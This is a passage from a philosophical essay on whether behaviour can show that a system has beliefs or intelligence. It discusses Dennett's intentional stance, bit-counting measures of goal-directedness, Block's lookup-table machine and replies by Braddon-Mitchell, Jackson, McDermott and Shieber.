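On this view, a falling stone counts as a device, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agent even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is on a "knife edge", because its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about equally simple.

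They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can respond only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. Described as an agent, it wants one of the four balloons and knows the maze. The table shows how many bits it takes to record each path under each description (fewer is better), converted from their published natural logarithms.

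| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A difference of ten bits is large. It means the straight path to the balloon is about a thousand times more probable under the agent description.

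The results depend heavily on which descriptions the experimenters allowed. The only goals on their list were the four balloons, which ruled out describing the triangle that follows the walls as wanting to avoid them. The path that switches between balloons takes 44 bits to describe if the agent may change goals. If it may not, the path takes 133 bits, and the device description would have won.

For the random path, both descriptions took slightly more bits than a plain list of the moves, which needs 200 bits for 100 moves in four directions. The method still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, because it considers only two possibilities. A criterion of belief should therefore require the belief description to do better than both the device description and a plain record of the behaviour. The experiment also tested goals more than beliefs, since the imagined agent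 always knew the maze. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, observe that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids of this sort.

The general version, in which a device can be any computer program, has a more serious difficulty. Such a program can contain a goal and a procedure for working out the best way to reach it, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a fixed penalty for the added procedure. The agent description can never beat the device description by more than this penalty, however much behaviour the observer collects. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which increases the penalty for agents described as devices. But then they have to penalize agent descriptions as well, or everything may start to look like an agent.

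### Later measures

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a different baseline, measuring how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. In its example, a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the goal of getting cheese scores one bit, the maximum. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits, and if it chooses at random, the score is zero.

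This measure excludes the lectern, which can do only one thing, so random guessing already predicts it perfectly. It does not exclude the thermostat, which would get a high score because random guessing predicts the switch badly and the goal of a warm room predicts it well. A mouse that simply turned towards any smell of cheese would also get a perfect score. Bennett asked whether the goal predicts more than a rule like the mouse's, and a comparison with random guessing can't show this.

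*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a theorem that for every deterministic system, there is some combination of goal and beliefs for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal. The mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). To find such a combination, we can suppose that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently ruin its chances of success. The theorem proves the point that the lectern example illustrates. McGregor and colleagues see it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognize agents from their behaviour.

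Counting bits largely meets that challenge. A belief that one must behave in exactly this way has to include a description of the behaviour, so it cannot be shorter than the device description it competes with. The theorem therefore shows that an observer can always attribute beliefs, but not that doing so is ever worthwhile. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their framework cannot rank attributions, and that explaining a real agent by such a belief would rarely be fruitful.

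Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reach a similar result for any system that keeps things within acceptable limits. When such a system is in a given state, an observer can treat it as believing that its surroundings are in one of the conditions that can accompany that state. This works even for a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. Requiring beliefs to change would exclude the doorstop and the lectern, but not a thermostat, which switches between at least two states as the room warms and cools.

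Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they doubt that any general method can separate such goals. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not how goal-directed the system objectively is. Dennett could accept most of this, since he allowed that two interpretations might predict a person's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. He would add that how well a description fits a system is itself a fact about that system.

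Recent work on language models has mostly compared them with an ideal agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, as one would expect of an agent that wanted to get there. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key on it about two thirds of the time.

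A pure goal account doesn't predict this detour. An observer could add either a rule about moving towards keys or a mild desire for keys, and would then have to ask which is shorter and predicts better in new grids. Arghal and colleagues did not compare the model with a rule-following device, so their results don't answer that question. As of September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats precise and measurable definitions of goal and belief as work to be done.

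### Nozick's Martians

All these comparisons are open to an objection from Nozick's Martians, who can predict people entirely from physics. If an engineer's knowledge shows that thermostats have no beliefs, the Martians' knowledge seems to show that people have none either. Whether people have beliefs would then depend on how clever the observer is.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. He imagines them watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicting exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the broker, or somebody else, could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who sees only particles doesn't see what all these possible orders have in common. Dennett compares this to failing to realize that different spark plugs can fit the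 same socket in an engine, which nobody can miss and still understand the engine.

He adds a contest in which a Martian and a human both predict what will follow Mrs Gardner's telephone call. They give the same answer, but the Martian has to calculate every movement along the way, so the human's success would look like magic to it.

Dennett admits a flaw in the story, since a Martian who makes a bet with a human is already treating that human as a believer. He also argues that creatures who observe, theorize and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs. This shows that the Martians would have the concept of belief, but not that they would need it to predict anyone else.

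The reply shows that a prediction from physics doesn't make belief redundant. Taken alone, however, it requires only that belief reveal a pattern that particle physics leaves out, and by that standard thermostats would again count as having beliefs. Thermostats work by many different mechanisms, as McCarthy pointed out, and a Martian who calculated the motion of the particles in each one would miss what they have in common.

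Dennett's wording is stricter than that, because he says the patterns in human behaviour can be described from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". This isn't true of thermostats. A rule about when the heating goes on and off describes what they have in common without mentioning belief, and it applies equally to metal strips and electronic sensors. The belief account should therefore be compared with the best simple description at any level, not just with physics. By that test a thermostat does not count as a believer, even for a householder who has never heard of the rule, because the test depends on whether a simpler description exists, not on who knows it. Dennett did not draw this conclusion, and continued to treat the thermostat as a believer, though a very poor example of one.

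A drawback of the stricter test is that it makes human belief depend on what other descriptions of people are possible. Bennett thought it incredible that physiology would find anything common to an animal's food-seeking that its other behaviour did not share. He was probably right, but this is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Suppose neuroscientists did find a short description of one mechanism behind all twenty routines. If the mechanism were a simple reflex, we would have good reason to stop attributing beliefs to the animal. If it computed which movements would bring food and then produced them, it would be closer to an explanation of how the animal believes things. The two descriptions might be equally long, so their length would not show which mechanism the scientists had found.

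## The view that internal processing matters

Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. On this view, even if two systems behave the same way and would do so in any other circumstances, one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

If psychologism is true, no purely behavioural test can establish that something thinks. To prove psychologism, Ned Block needed to describe a system that would pass the best possible behavioural test but obviously not think. He therefore spent much of his paper improving the test on his opponents' behalf.

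### A better Turing test

Block started from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If intelligence is defined as passing, the test can never be wrong, so nobody could say that an intelligent machine failed because of a fault or that a stupid one passed by luck. To allow for such accidents, Block changed the definition from passing the test to being disposed to pass it.

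The judge was a bigger problem. An expert might recognize an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and fail it unfairly, while a naive judge might pass a machine with no intelligence. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA impressed his secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later restatement of his argument, Block describes a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum where he was a referee. Five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a person. The program's set topic was "whimsical conversation", and the judges all played along. It seems silly to let whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. Asking the judge to decide whether the machine is intelligent would be no better, because that would define intelligence by somebody's opinion of it.

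Block therefore removed the judge from the definition of intelligence. He assumed for the sake of argument that behaviourists could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning anything mental, although he doubted they could. Intelligence in conversation would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody makes. A machine could no longer count as intelligent just because the judge failed to think of a hard question.

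Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states by behaviour:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do because of one mental state depends on their other mental states. For example, a man who wants an ice cream will take the one he is offered only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour.
- Putnam imagined perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it. Other perfect actors could behave as if they were in pain while feeling nothing.
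- Paralysed people can be in pain without being able to do any of the things that people in pain usually do.

These objections show that an intelligent system might not be disposed to reply sensibly, perhaps because it believes that seeming clever is against its interests. Block therefore changed "disposition" to "capacity". Roughly, a disposition is a set of facts of the form "given input *i*, the system produces output *o*". A capacity also depends on the system's internal state, so the facts have the form "given state *s* and input *i*, the system produces output *o*". In a person, *s* might include a willingness to answer and working fingers. A paralysed philosopher and a clever person pretending to be stupid both have the capacity to reply sensibly.

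The objections also fail to show that something could have this capacity without being intelligent. Anyone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how someone without intelligence could pretend to be intelligent under any questioning, since that pretence seems to require intelligence. No combination of beliefs and desires seems able to replace intelligence either. Block called the improved definition the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. A strict behaviourist might object that it mentions internal states, but Block was happy to allow them because he meant to show that the definition still failed.

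### How the machine works

Block calls a string of sentences *typable* if a person could type them all within an hour. Only finitely many strings are typable, because a keyboard has finitely many keys and people can type only so fast. He calls a typable string *sensible* if one can read it as a conversation in which at least one speaker, say the second, makes sense throughout. The first speaker may type gibberish, as long as the second replies as a sensible person might.

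A large team of programmers lists all the sensible strings and records them on tape. No real team could do this, but Block thought that a definition of intelligence should also give the right answer about machines that are only logically possible. The machine then does the following:

1. The judge types a sentence, *A*.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with *A*, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, *B*.
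3. The judge types another sentence, *C*. The machine finds all the strings that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence.
4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is up.

It always finds a string, because the tape includes everything the judge could type at each point, with a sensible reply to each.

In a second version of the machine, the programmers arrange the entries as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those remarks, and so on. Every conversation is a path down the tree, and the machine only has to keep track of its position on that path.

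The tree needs fewer entries than a tape that lists every conversation separately, because conversations that start in the same way share their first entries. Suppose the judge could choose from ten remarks at each turn, the conversation lasted three turns and the programmers wrote one reply to each remark. There would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible conversations, so the tape would contain 3,000 replies. The tree would contain only 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110.

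Block suggested that the programmers make the replies convincing by imagining a particular person. He chose an aunt, called Bertha in the original paper and Bubbles in the restatement, whose nephew has brought her to the teletype room to answer silly questions. The first two exchanges below come from Block, and the third is made up.

The judge begins by asking Aunt Bubbles to explain general relativity. The machine finds this sentence among the opening remarks and prints the stored reply, which tells the judge to ask her nephew, since he is the professor. The judge then types a meaningless row of x's and y's. The machine finds this row on the list below the first reply and prints a reply saying that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Finally, the judge asks what else her nephew warned her about. The machine finds the question on the list below the second reply and prints, "Physics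 questions."

The last reply is a joke about the judge's first question. A programmer wrote it for that place in the tree, knowing what the judge must have typed to get there, and the machine gave it without going back to the question. If the judge had opened by asking what her nephew had warned her about, the machine would have reached a different entry. The version that searches strings could give the same reply, but would find it by comparing the whole conversation so far with the strings on its tape.

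Both versions are intelligent by the improved definition. Block thought it obvious that neither is more intelligent than a toaster, and in the restatement he changed the toaster to a jukebox. The jukebox is the better comparison because it also plays whatever recording goes with the button pressed.

The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, as the definition requires. A behaviourist might object that it only passes on what other people think, like a two-way radio. A person who talks to a clever friend by radio hears sensible replies from it, but the radio itself has no such capacity. Block pointed out that the friend has to hear each remark before answering it, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything, so the machine isn't relaying the judge's remarks to them.

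Block also extended the argument beyond typed conversation, using his point that the senses can deliver only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. He relied less on human physiology than on the thought that nobody would deny intelligence to Martians just because their eyes sent the brain pictures made of black and white dots. Programmers could list every possible sequence and store a suitable movement for each, and a robot with this table could act as intelligently as a person in any situation. Giving a machine eyes and ears, as Dennett did with his thermostat, therefore does not rule out lookup tables.

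### Echoes, grandmasters and Martians

Block rejected the objection that if his machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers, the same must be true of every machine that people build. Engineers might one day build an intelligent machine by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if it is mainly the result of the parents' efforts. But if Block's machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the particular programmer who thought of that pun as a reply in that exact conversation.

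Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by performance. He answered with the story of a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move against the second, then copies the second's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who learns how Jones does it will stop thinking him a genius, without having changed the meaning of "genius". The ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead if it only echoes someone else's intelligence. Block adds that, according to the philosopher Georges Rey, the story is true.

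The chess story answers the charge of redefinition, but Jones is more like the radio than like Block's machine, because the grandmasters see and respond to each move. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, 2007) describes a closer parallel, in which a player owns a chart where experts have written the best reply to every possible move. This player needs no help during the game and plays very well, but need not be any good at chess. Changing one rule could make the chart useless. The experts could add branches for every possible rule change, but the longer chart would not make the player any better at chess.

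Block also faced the charge of chauvinism, or prejudice in favour of minds that work as ours do. He asks readers to imagine Martians who behave just as humans do. The two peoples trade, learn each other's languages and enjoy each other's films. Then their psychologists discover that human and Martian minds work very differently. One species might reason directly with sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation that allows simpler rules. To conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent would be crude prejudice. Psychologism doesn't imply that conclusion, because it requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, and many other kinds may be able to.

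Block said the machine is unintelligent because its processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, not merely because it works differently from us. He could not say what this richness is, except that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He thought he didn't need to say more, because a person can reject a definition without having a better one. For example, anyone could reject a definition of life that implied that paper clips are alive.

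Block's argument is a fair way to refute a definition, but it gives little help in judging systems that work neither like people nor like lookup tables. Similarly, knowing that paper clips are not alive doesn't help us decide whether viruses are.

He also considered what he would say if people turned out to be machines of this kind. He wasn't sure, but thought he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent, if "intelligence" means whatever goes on in human beings. He compared the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" In any case, he thought the evidence against the suggestion was overwhelming, since it would require someone to have recorded his arguments and the reader's objections long ago and put both in the reader's brain.

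### A table that nobody wrote

Block says that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary. In a footnote, he rejects the explanation suggested by the stories about the pun and the chess player, that somebody else did the thinking. If a cosmic accident produced an identical machine, its puns would not echo anyone's intelligence, because nobody would have thought of them. Block says that this machine would be just as unintelligent as the first, since its processing would be the same. Only the explanation of why it seems intelligent would change, from the programmers' work to luck.

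The footnote shows that Block objects to how the machine works now, whatever its history. It also rules out repairing the predictive criterion by denying beliefs to any system whose replies a thinking being prepared in advance. That change would exclude the machine the programmers made, but not an identical one that arose by accident.

The accidental machine also weakens Block's case somewhat. We can credit the original machine's clever replies to its programmers, which makes it easier to accept that the machine has no intelligence of its own. The accidental machine has no programmers to credit, so to accept Block's conclusion we have to see that the processing itself is unintelligent. I expect most people will still agree, but Block has little to offer anyone who doesn't, because he can't say what the processing lacks.

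### From intelligence to belief

Block says little about whether his machine has beliefs. In another footnote, he remarks that it isn't like Putnam's perfect actors, who want to give a false impression, because it has no mental states at all. That would mean it has no beliefs. But he had argued only that the machine isn't intelligent, and a further argument is needed to show that it has no mental states.

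Block found it plausible that being intelligent consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. On this view, a system could lack intelligence because it has no beliefs, or because its beliefs don't affect one another properly. Someone who agrees with McCarthy that a thermostat has three beliefs could therefore say that Block's machine has beliefs but doesn't think. Ruling this out requires the further premise that a state isn't a belief unless it interacts with other states in roughly the way beliefs do.

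The older objections to behaviourism don't work against Dennett either. They refute attempts to define each belief or desire by its own typical behaviour, but he attributes beliefs and desires in groups. He can agree with Chisholm and Geach that a man who wants an ice cream will act differently depending on what he believes about the thing in front of him.

The lookup table is a greater threat to Dennett. In the restatement, Block says it refutes any view on which there can be no mental difference without a behavioural difference. He credits the philosopher Stephen White, who independently invented the same machine, with pointing out that many opponents of behaviourism hold such a view. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar list Dennett's theory of belief and desire among those the example seems to refute. An observer who attributes to Aunt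 Bubbles the belief that her nephew is a professor, based on everything she would say, would have exactly the same evidence for attributing it to the machine. Whether attributing beliefs would also be the best way to predict the machine depends partly on whether its table has a shorter description.

The threat to the predictive criterion also depends on which version of the machine we consider. If the tape holds every sensible string, the machine might tell one judge that it grew up in Leeds and another that it grew up in Hull, without contradicting itself in either conversation. Before it mentions one of these cities, attributing a belief about its childhood would not help anyone predict what it will print. By that criterion, this machine would therefore have few lasting beliefs. It is much harder to exclude a machine that always answers as Aunt Bubbles would. Block thought the programmers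 could work out her exact replies from a psychological theory about her.

### Why stored replies are not thoughts

The name "Blockhead" comes from Frank Jackson, who used it in 1993. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the example against a view they call input-output functionalism. On this view, mental states are real internal causes of behaviour, but it doesn't matter how they work as long as they connect the right inputs with the right outputs. In the same way, anything that makes a signal suitably bigger is an amplifier, whatever its circuits.

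Their Blockhead is a twin of a particular man. The first row of its table lists every combination of light, pressure and so on that could reach the surface of the man's body at the first moment of his life. The next row gives his response to each, and the table continues for 150 years. A chip containing this table controls a body that looks like his. The twin would do exactly what the man would do in any situation, but they conclude that it has no mental life.

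They don't think the reason is that somebody fixed its responses in advance. If determinism is true, everything anyone does was fixed in advance, yet people still think. They also reject the suggestion that we should distrust our intuitions because the case is so fantastic. It resembles familiar cases, such as that of a person who can find square roots only by looking them up in a printed table, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

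Their own explanation covers belief as well as intelligence. A state is the belief that *if P then Q* partly because, together with the belief that *P*, it tends to cause the belief that *Q*. More generally, earlier thoughts must cause later ones in the right way. If a scientist uses a brain probe to make someone think of a mathematical proof, the proof is not a sign of that person's intelligence.

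Blockhead lacks these connections. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the term "active node" for the part of the table that Blockhead is about to search. Blockhead's history determines which node is active but not what the node contains, since all the entries have been there from the start. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe leads the cook to the sauce recipe but has no effect on what goes into the sauce.

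Suppose a man learns on Monday that the baker's shop has closed for good. On Tuesday he tells a neighbour about it and buys his bread somewhere else. If he had forgotten the news, he would have done neither. The man's belief that the shop has closed produces both responses, whereas his twin has a separate table entry for each. An engineer could change the first entry without affecting the second, and the twin would then recommend the baker's to the neighbour before going elsewhere for bread.

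A defender of the twin might point instead to its place in the table. If the engineer moved the twin to the node it would have reached had the shop stayed open, it would both recommend the baker's and go there. In that sense, its place carries the information that the shop has closed. But its place carries information about everything else that has happened to the twin in the same way, and the twin doesn't work out any of its later responses from that information. By Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's standard, this is still too little for belief.

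Their account partly explains the richness that Block couldn't define, and it applies equally to a table produced by a cosmic accident. But it gives only a necessary condition. They note that a sundial's state on Monday is a major cause of its state on Tuesday, so a later state can depend on an earlier one without any thinking. The condition excludes Blockhead, but we would need something else to exclude the thermostat.

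Block had hoped that psychologism would support doubts about functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Some functionalists defended their view by saying that internal differences don't affect whether something has a mind unless they affect its behaviour. Block's machine undermines that defence. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that functionalism survives, as long as it includes what everyone already knows about how beliefs arise from earlier beliefs. Block's view of intelligence may be close to this. Pautz and Stoljar report that he is sympathetic to the idea that being intelligent is having a certain computational property, which scientists would have to discover.

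### The Martian marionette

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case, which was about belief from the beginning, in his 1983 book *Sense and Content*. He imagined a human body with no brain, which he called The Body. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite number of conditional statements about what a typical human would do, given any history and any current stimulation, so The Body behaves just as a human would. Peacocke concluded that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

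Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, doubts that many situations have a typical human response, and suggests giving The Body a particular character instead. She also quotes Peacocke's reason for his verdict, which is that The Body and its computer have no states related to one another in the way people ordinarily take belief, experience, memory and intention to be related. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain what is wrong with Blockhead in a similar way.

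Byrne argues in *Interpretivism* that the Martians are a distraction, although the word "marionette" suggests that The Body has no beliefs because somebody else is controlling it. Shrinking the computer and putting it in The Body's head should not change our opinion of The Body's mental life. If the Martians did matter, an observer would first have to find out whether they were genuine thinkers, and they might themselves be marionettes controlled from Venus.

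Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. Cameron rejects it, and argues that both The Body and Block's machine should count as thinkers.

Near the end of his paper, Block describes another kind of machine, which calculates what a particular person would do instead of looking it up. One version calculates the movements of every particle in the person's body, while others use a theory of the person's neurons or psychology. He suggests that these machines are arguably unintelligent too, since calculating how a philosopher's particles move is not the same as doing philosophy.

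To support this, he imagines replacing the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing another person's psychological mechanisms. When a judge asks in English who that other person's favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that the reply would be the noise "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer.

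These machines do far more than look up an entry, so Block can't object that their processing is too simple. In a footnote he objects instead that the causal relations among the states of a machine like the tiny person's robot don't mirror those among our mental states. This is hard to reconcile with his view that Martians could be intelligent even if they process information differently from us, unless the resemblance can be quite loose.

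It also isn't obviously true of a machine that calculates from a psychological theory. Suppose the machine simulates the man who learned that the baker's had closed. It calculates his intention to go elsewhere from one record of his belief about the shop and another of his desire for bread. Changing the record of the belief would change both where he goes and what he tells his neighbour. The machine's states therefore affect one another in much the way that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require. Block admitted that his argument about these machines was incomplete, and it is much less convincing than his argument about lookup tables.

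## Defences of behavioural criteria against Block

Block meant his machine as a counterexample to a behavioural definition, and one can reject such a definition while still using behaviour as a test. Chemists can rely on litmus paper to detect acid, although being an acid doesn't consist in turning litmus red. Similarly, sensible conversation might be excellent evidence that a system has beliefs even if having beliefs consists in something else. Dennett made the stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in the right way. Some replies to Block, if they succeed, defend a definition of this kind, while others defend only the use of behaviour as evidence.

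### How large the table would be

The obvious objection to Block is that nobody could build his machine. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. Each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10^15, so there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 of them, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This growth is called *combinatorial explosion*.

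The tree version of the machine is smaller, but still far too large to build. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, the tree has about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful count of what a judge might type. If a remark can have 500 characters and the keyboard offers 95 of them, there are about 7 × 10^988 possible remarks. Most are gibberish, so he limited the judge to the 10,000 most common words, a few invented ones and a little punctuation. That leaves about 3 × 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. The Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, is the scale below which physicists doubt that anything could store information. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, so even the list of opening remarks would not fit in it. A table for fifty exchanges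 would need more than 10^18,000 entries. McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently because of a multiplication error.

The entries would also have to specify when to print each character. If the judge asked Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702, then to divide 40,803 by 203, she would take longer over the division. The table would need constant updating to cover the news, unless the programmers chose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for twenty-five years.

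Block's main answer to these defences is that a single logically possible exception refutes a definition. A commenter posting as NedBlock (2010), presumably Block himself, wrote that the machine is impossible "but that is OK because the point is a conceptual one".

Someone could instead offer the definition as a law of psychology and say that a law need not cover impossible machines. Block replies that the limits on storage come from physics. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people might still think exactly as they do now. Similarly, people with ordinary human minds could live in a universe with unlimited storage, alongside his machine. The machine would then be an exception to the supposed law even though human psychology had not changed.

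He adds a more general argument in a footnote. Suppose that in the actual world everything that can converse sensibly is intelligent, and everything intelligent can converse sensibly. This is hardly a basic law of nature, so something must explain it. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and anything with this structure can converse. If so, we should identify intelligence with the structure, just as chemists identify acidity with the property that makes litmus turn red.

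I think Block is right about definitions, but it is less clear that Turing offered a definition. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. The fact that nobody could build Block's lookup table matters a great deal to a claim about the actual world.

### Conversations with no fixed end

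The table is also finite. If the programmers prepare it for hour-long conversations, it contains no replies for the sixty-first minute, so a judge who chose the length of each conversation at random would eventually expose the machine. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred, so if intelligence required being able to converse for any length of time, people would not be intelligent. The table only has to cover conversations as long as a person could sustain.

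A better version of the objection borrows an idea from linguistics. Noam Chomsky says that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only things like boredom, limited memory and death prevent them from using it. Without such interference, a person could presumably go on conversing forever, but the machine could not, because its limit comes from the table itself.

Block accepts this difference. But to describe it, we have to distinguish the language-processing mechanism from memory, motivation and emotion, and then say what that mechanism would do with unlimited memory. This is already a theory of internal processing, which a strict behaviourist cannot use.

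One could try to avoid such a theory by ignoring only death from old age. However, human memory is finite, and Block points out that people may be unable to erase what they have stored. An immortal person would then run out of room and stop making sense. If people can erase old memories, the programmers could join the end of each conversation to its beginning. Someone who remembers only the last two hundred years of conversation would not notice that it repeats every thousand. The programmers could also keep adding to the tape during the test, as long as they never saw what the judge typed.

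These answers succeed against a definition that mentions only behaviour. But Chomsky's idea identifies a real difference between people and lookup tables, and a definition that also mentions processing can take that difference into account.

### What passing the test would prove

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle. He asks what a judge could conclude if a real machine passed the test. He has to rule out two ways a machine might pass without intelligence: by typing at random and happening to produce sensible replies, or by having memorized them.

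To deal with luck, he borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions and accepts a small, calculable chance of error. For example, suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its points and asks the prover which network it was. The prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

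Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. Here a system has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, including those it will never have. A judge samples *k* conversations at random and passes the system if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity will pass is then less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000.

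A table that covers every conversation has the general capacity, so this calculation doesn't exclude it. Here Shieber relies on the size of the universe:

1. If one could store a bit in every cube a Planck length across, a cubic metre would hold about 10^105 bits.
2. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the big bang has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres. It could therefore hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up generously to 10^200.
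3. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information. The number of likely conversations therefore doubles with each character, and a table for conversations of *n* characters needs about 2^*n* entries.
4. This number reaches 10^200 when *n* is about 670. That is 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

The result hardly depends on the estimate in step 2. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be only about 4,000 characters, which people can speak in less than five minutes.

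Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit by considering how long the machine would take to reach its entries. No signal travels faster than light, so an entry forty light-seconds away is useless in a conversation that lasts thirty-seven seconds. The table must therefore be much smaller than the universe, and its limit no longer depends on how large or old the universe is. Shieber's calculations give these maximum lengths:

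| Where the machine keeps its table | Longest conversation the table can cover |
|---|---|
| Throughout the universe, with one bit per Planck-sized cube | 36.6 seconds |
| At the same density, but close enough to use in time | About 27 seconds |
| Close enough to use in time, with storage limited by surface area | About 18 seconds |
| Within a radius of one mile, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

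The limit based on surface area comes from work on quantum gravity. According to this principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside it divides. This also counts against Block's speculation that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, with creatures as small as electrons doing the recording.

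If a machine repeatedly holds sensible conversations lasting a minute or more, the judge can be practically certain that it isn't using a complete table. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, the judge also needs the premise that anything able to converse without such a table is intelligent. Shieber does not claim to have proved this premise, only that Block's argument fails to refute the test, and he says that some other argument might refute it.

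The proof also convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads a transcript can't tell whether the judge chose questions freely or kept to topics the program handles well. Shieber describes a six-line program that sends each of two judges' remarks to the other. The judges would have a sensible conversation, though the program contributes nothing to it.

A more serious gap is that the bound applies only to complete tables. Block pointed out that people in long tests misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine could match a person without being perfect. He suggested combining a fairly small number of stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's, and perhaps limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words.

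McDermott thinks this underestimates the problem. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and promises to ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can merge these branches by storing the name and inserting it when the question comes. But a few such tricks would make little difference to a table of that size, and a program with enough of them to pass might itself be intelligent. Block never showed that a program with only a few tricks could pass, so Shieber's argument still supports treating conversation as good evidence of intelligence, though not as the definition of it, and Shieber doesn't claim otherwise.

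### Making the limit part of the definition

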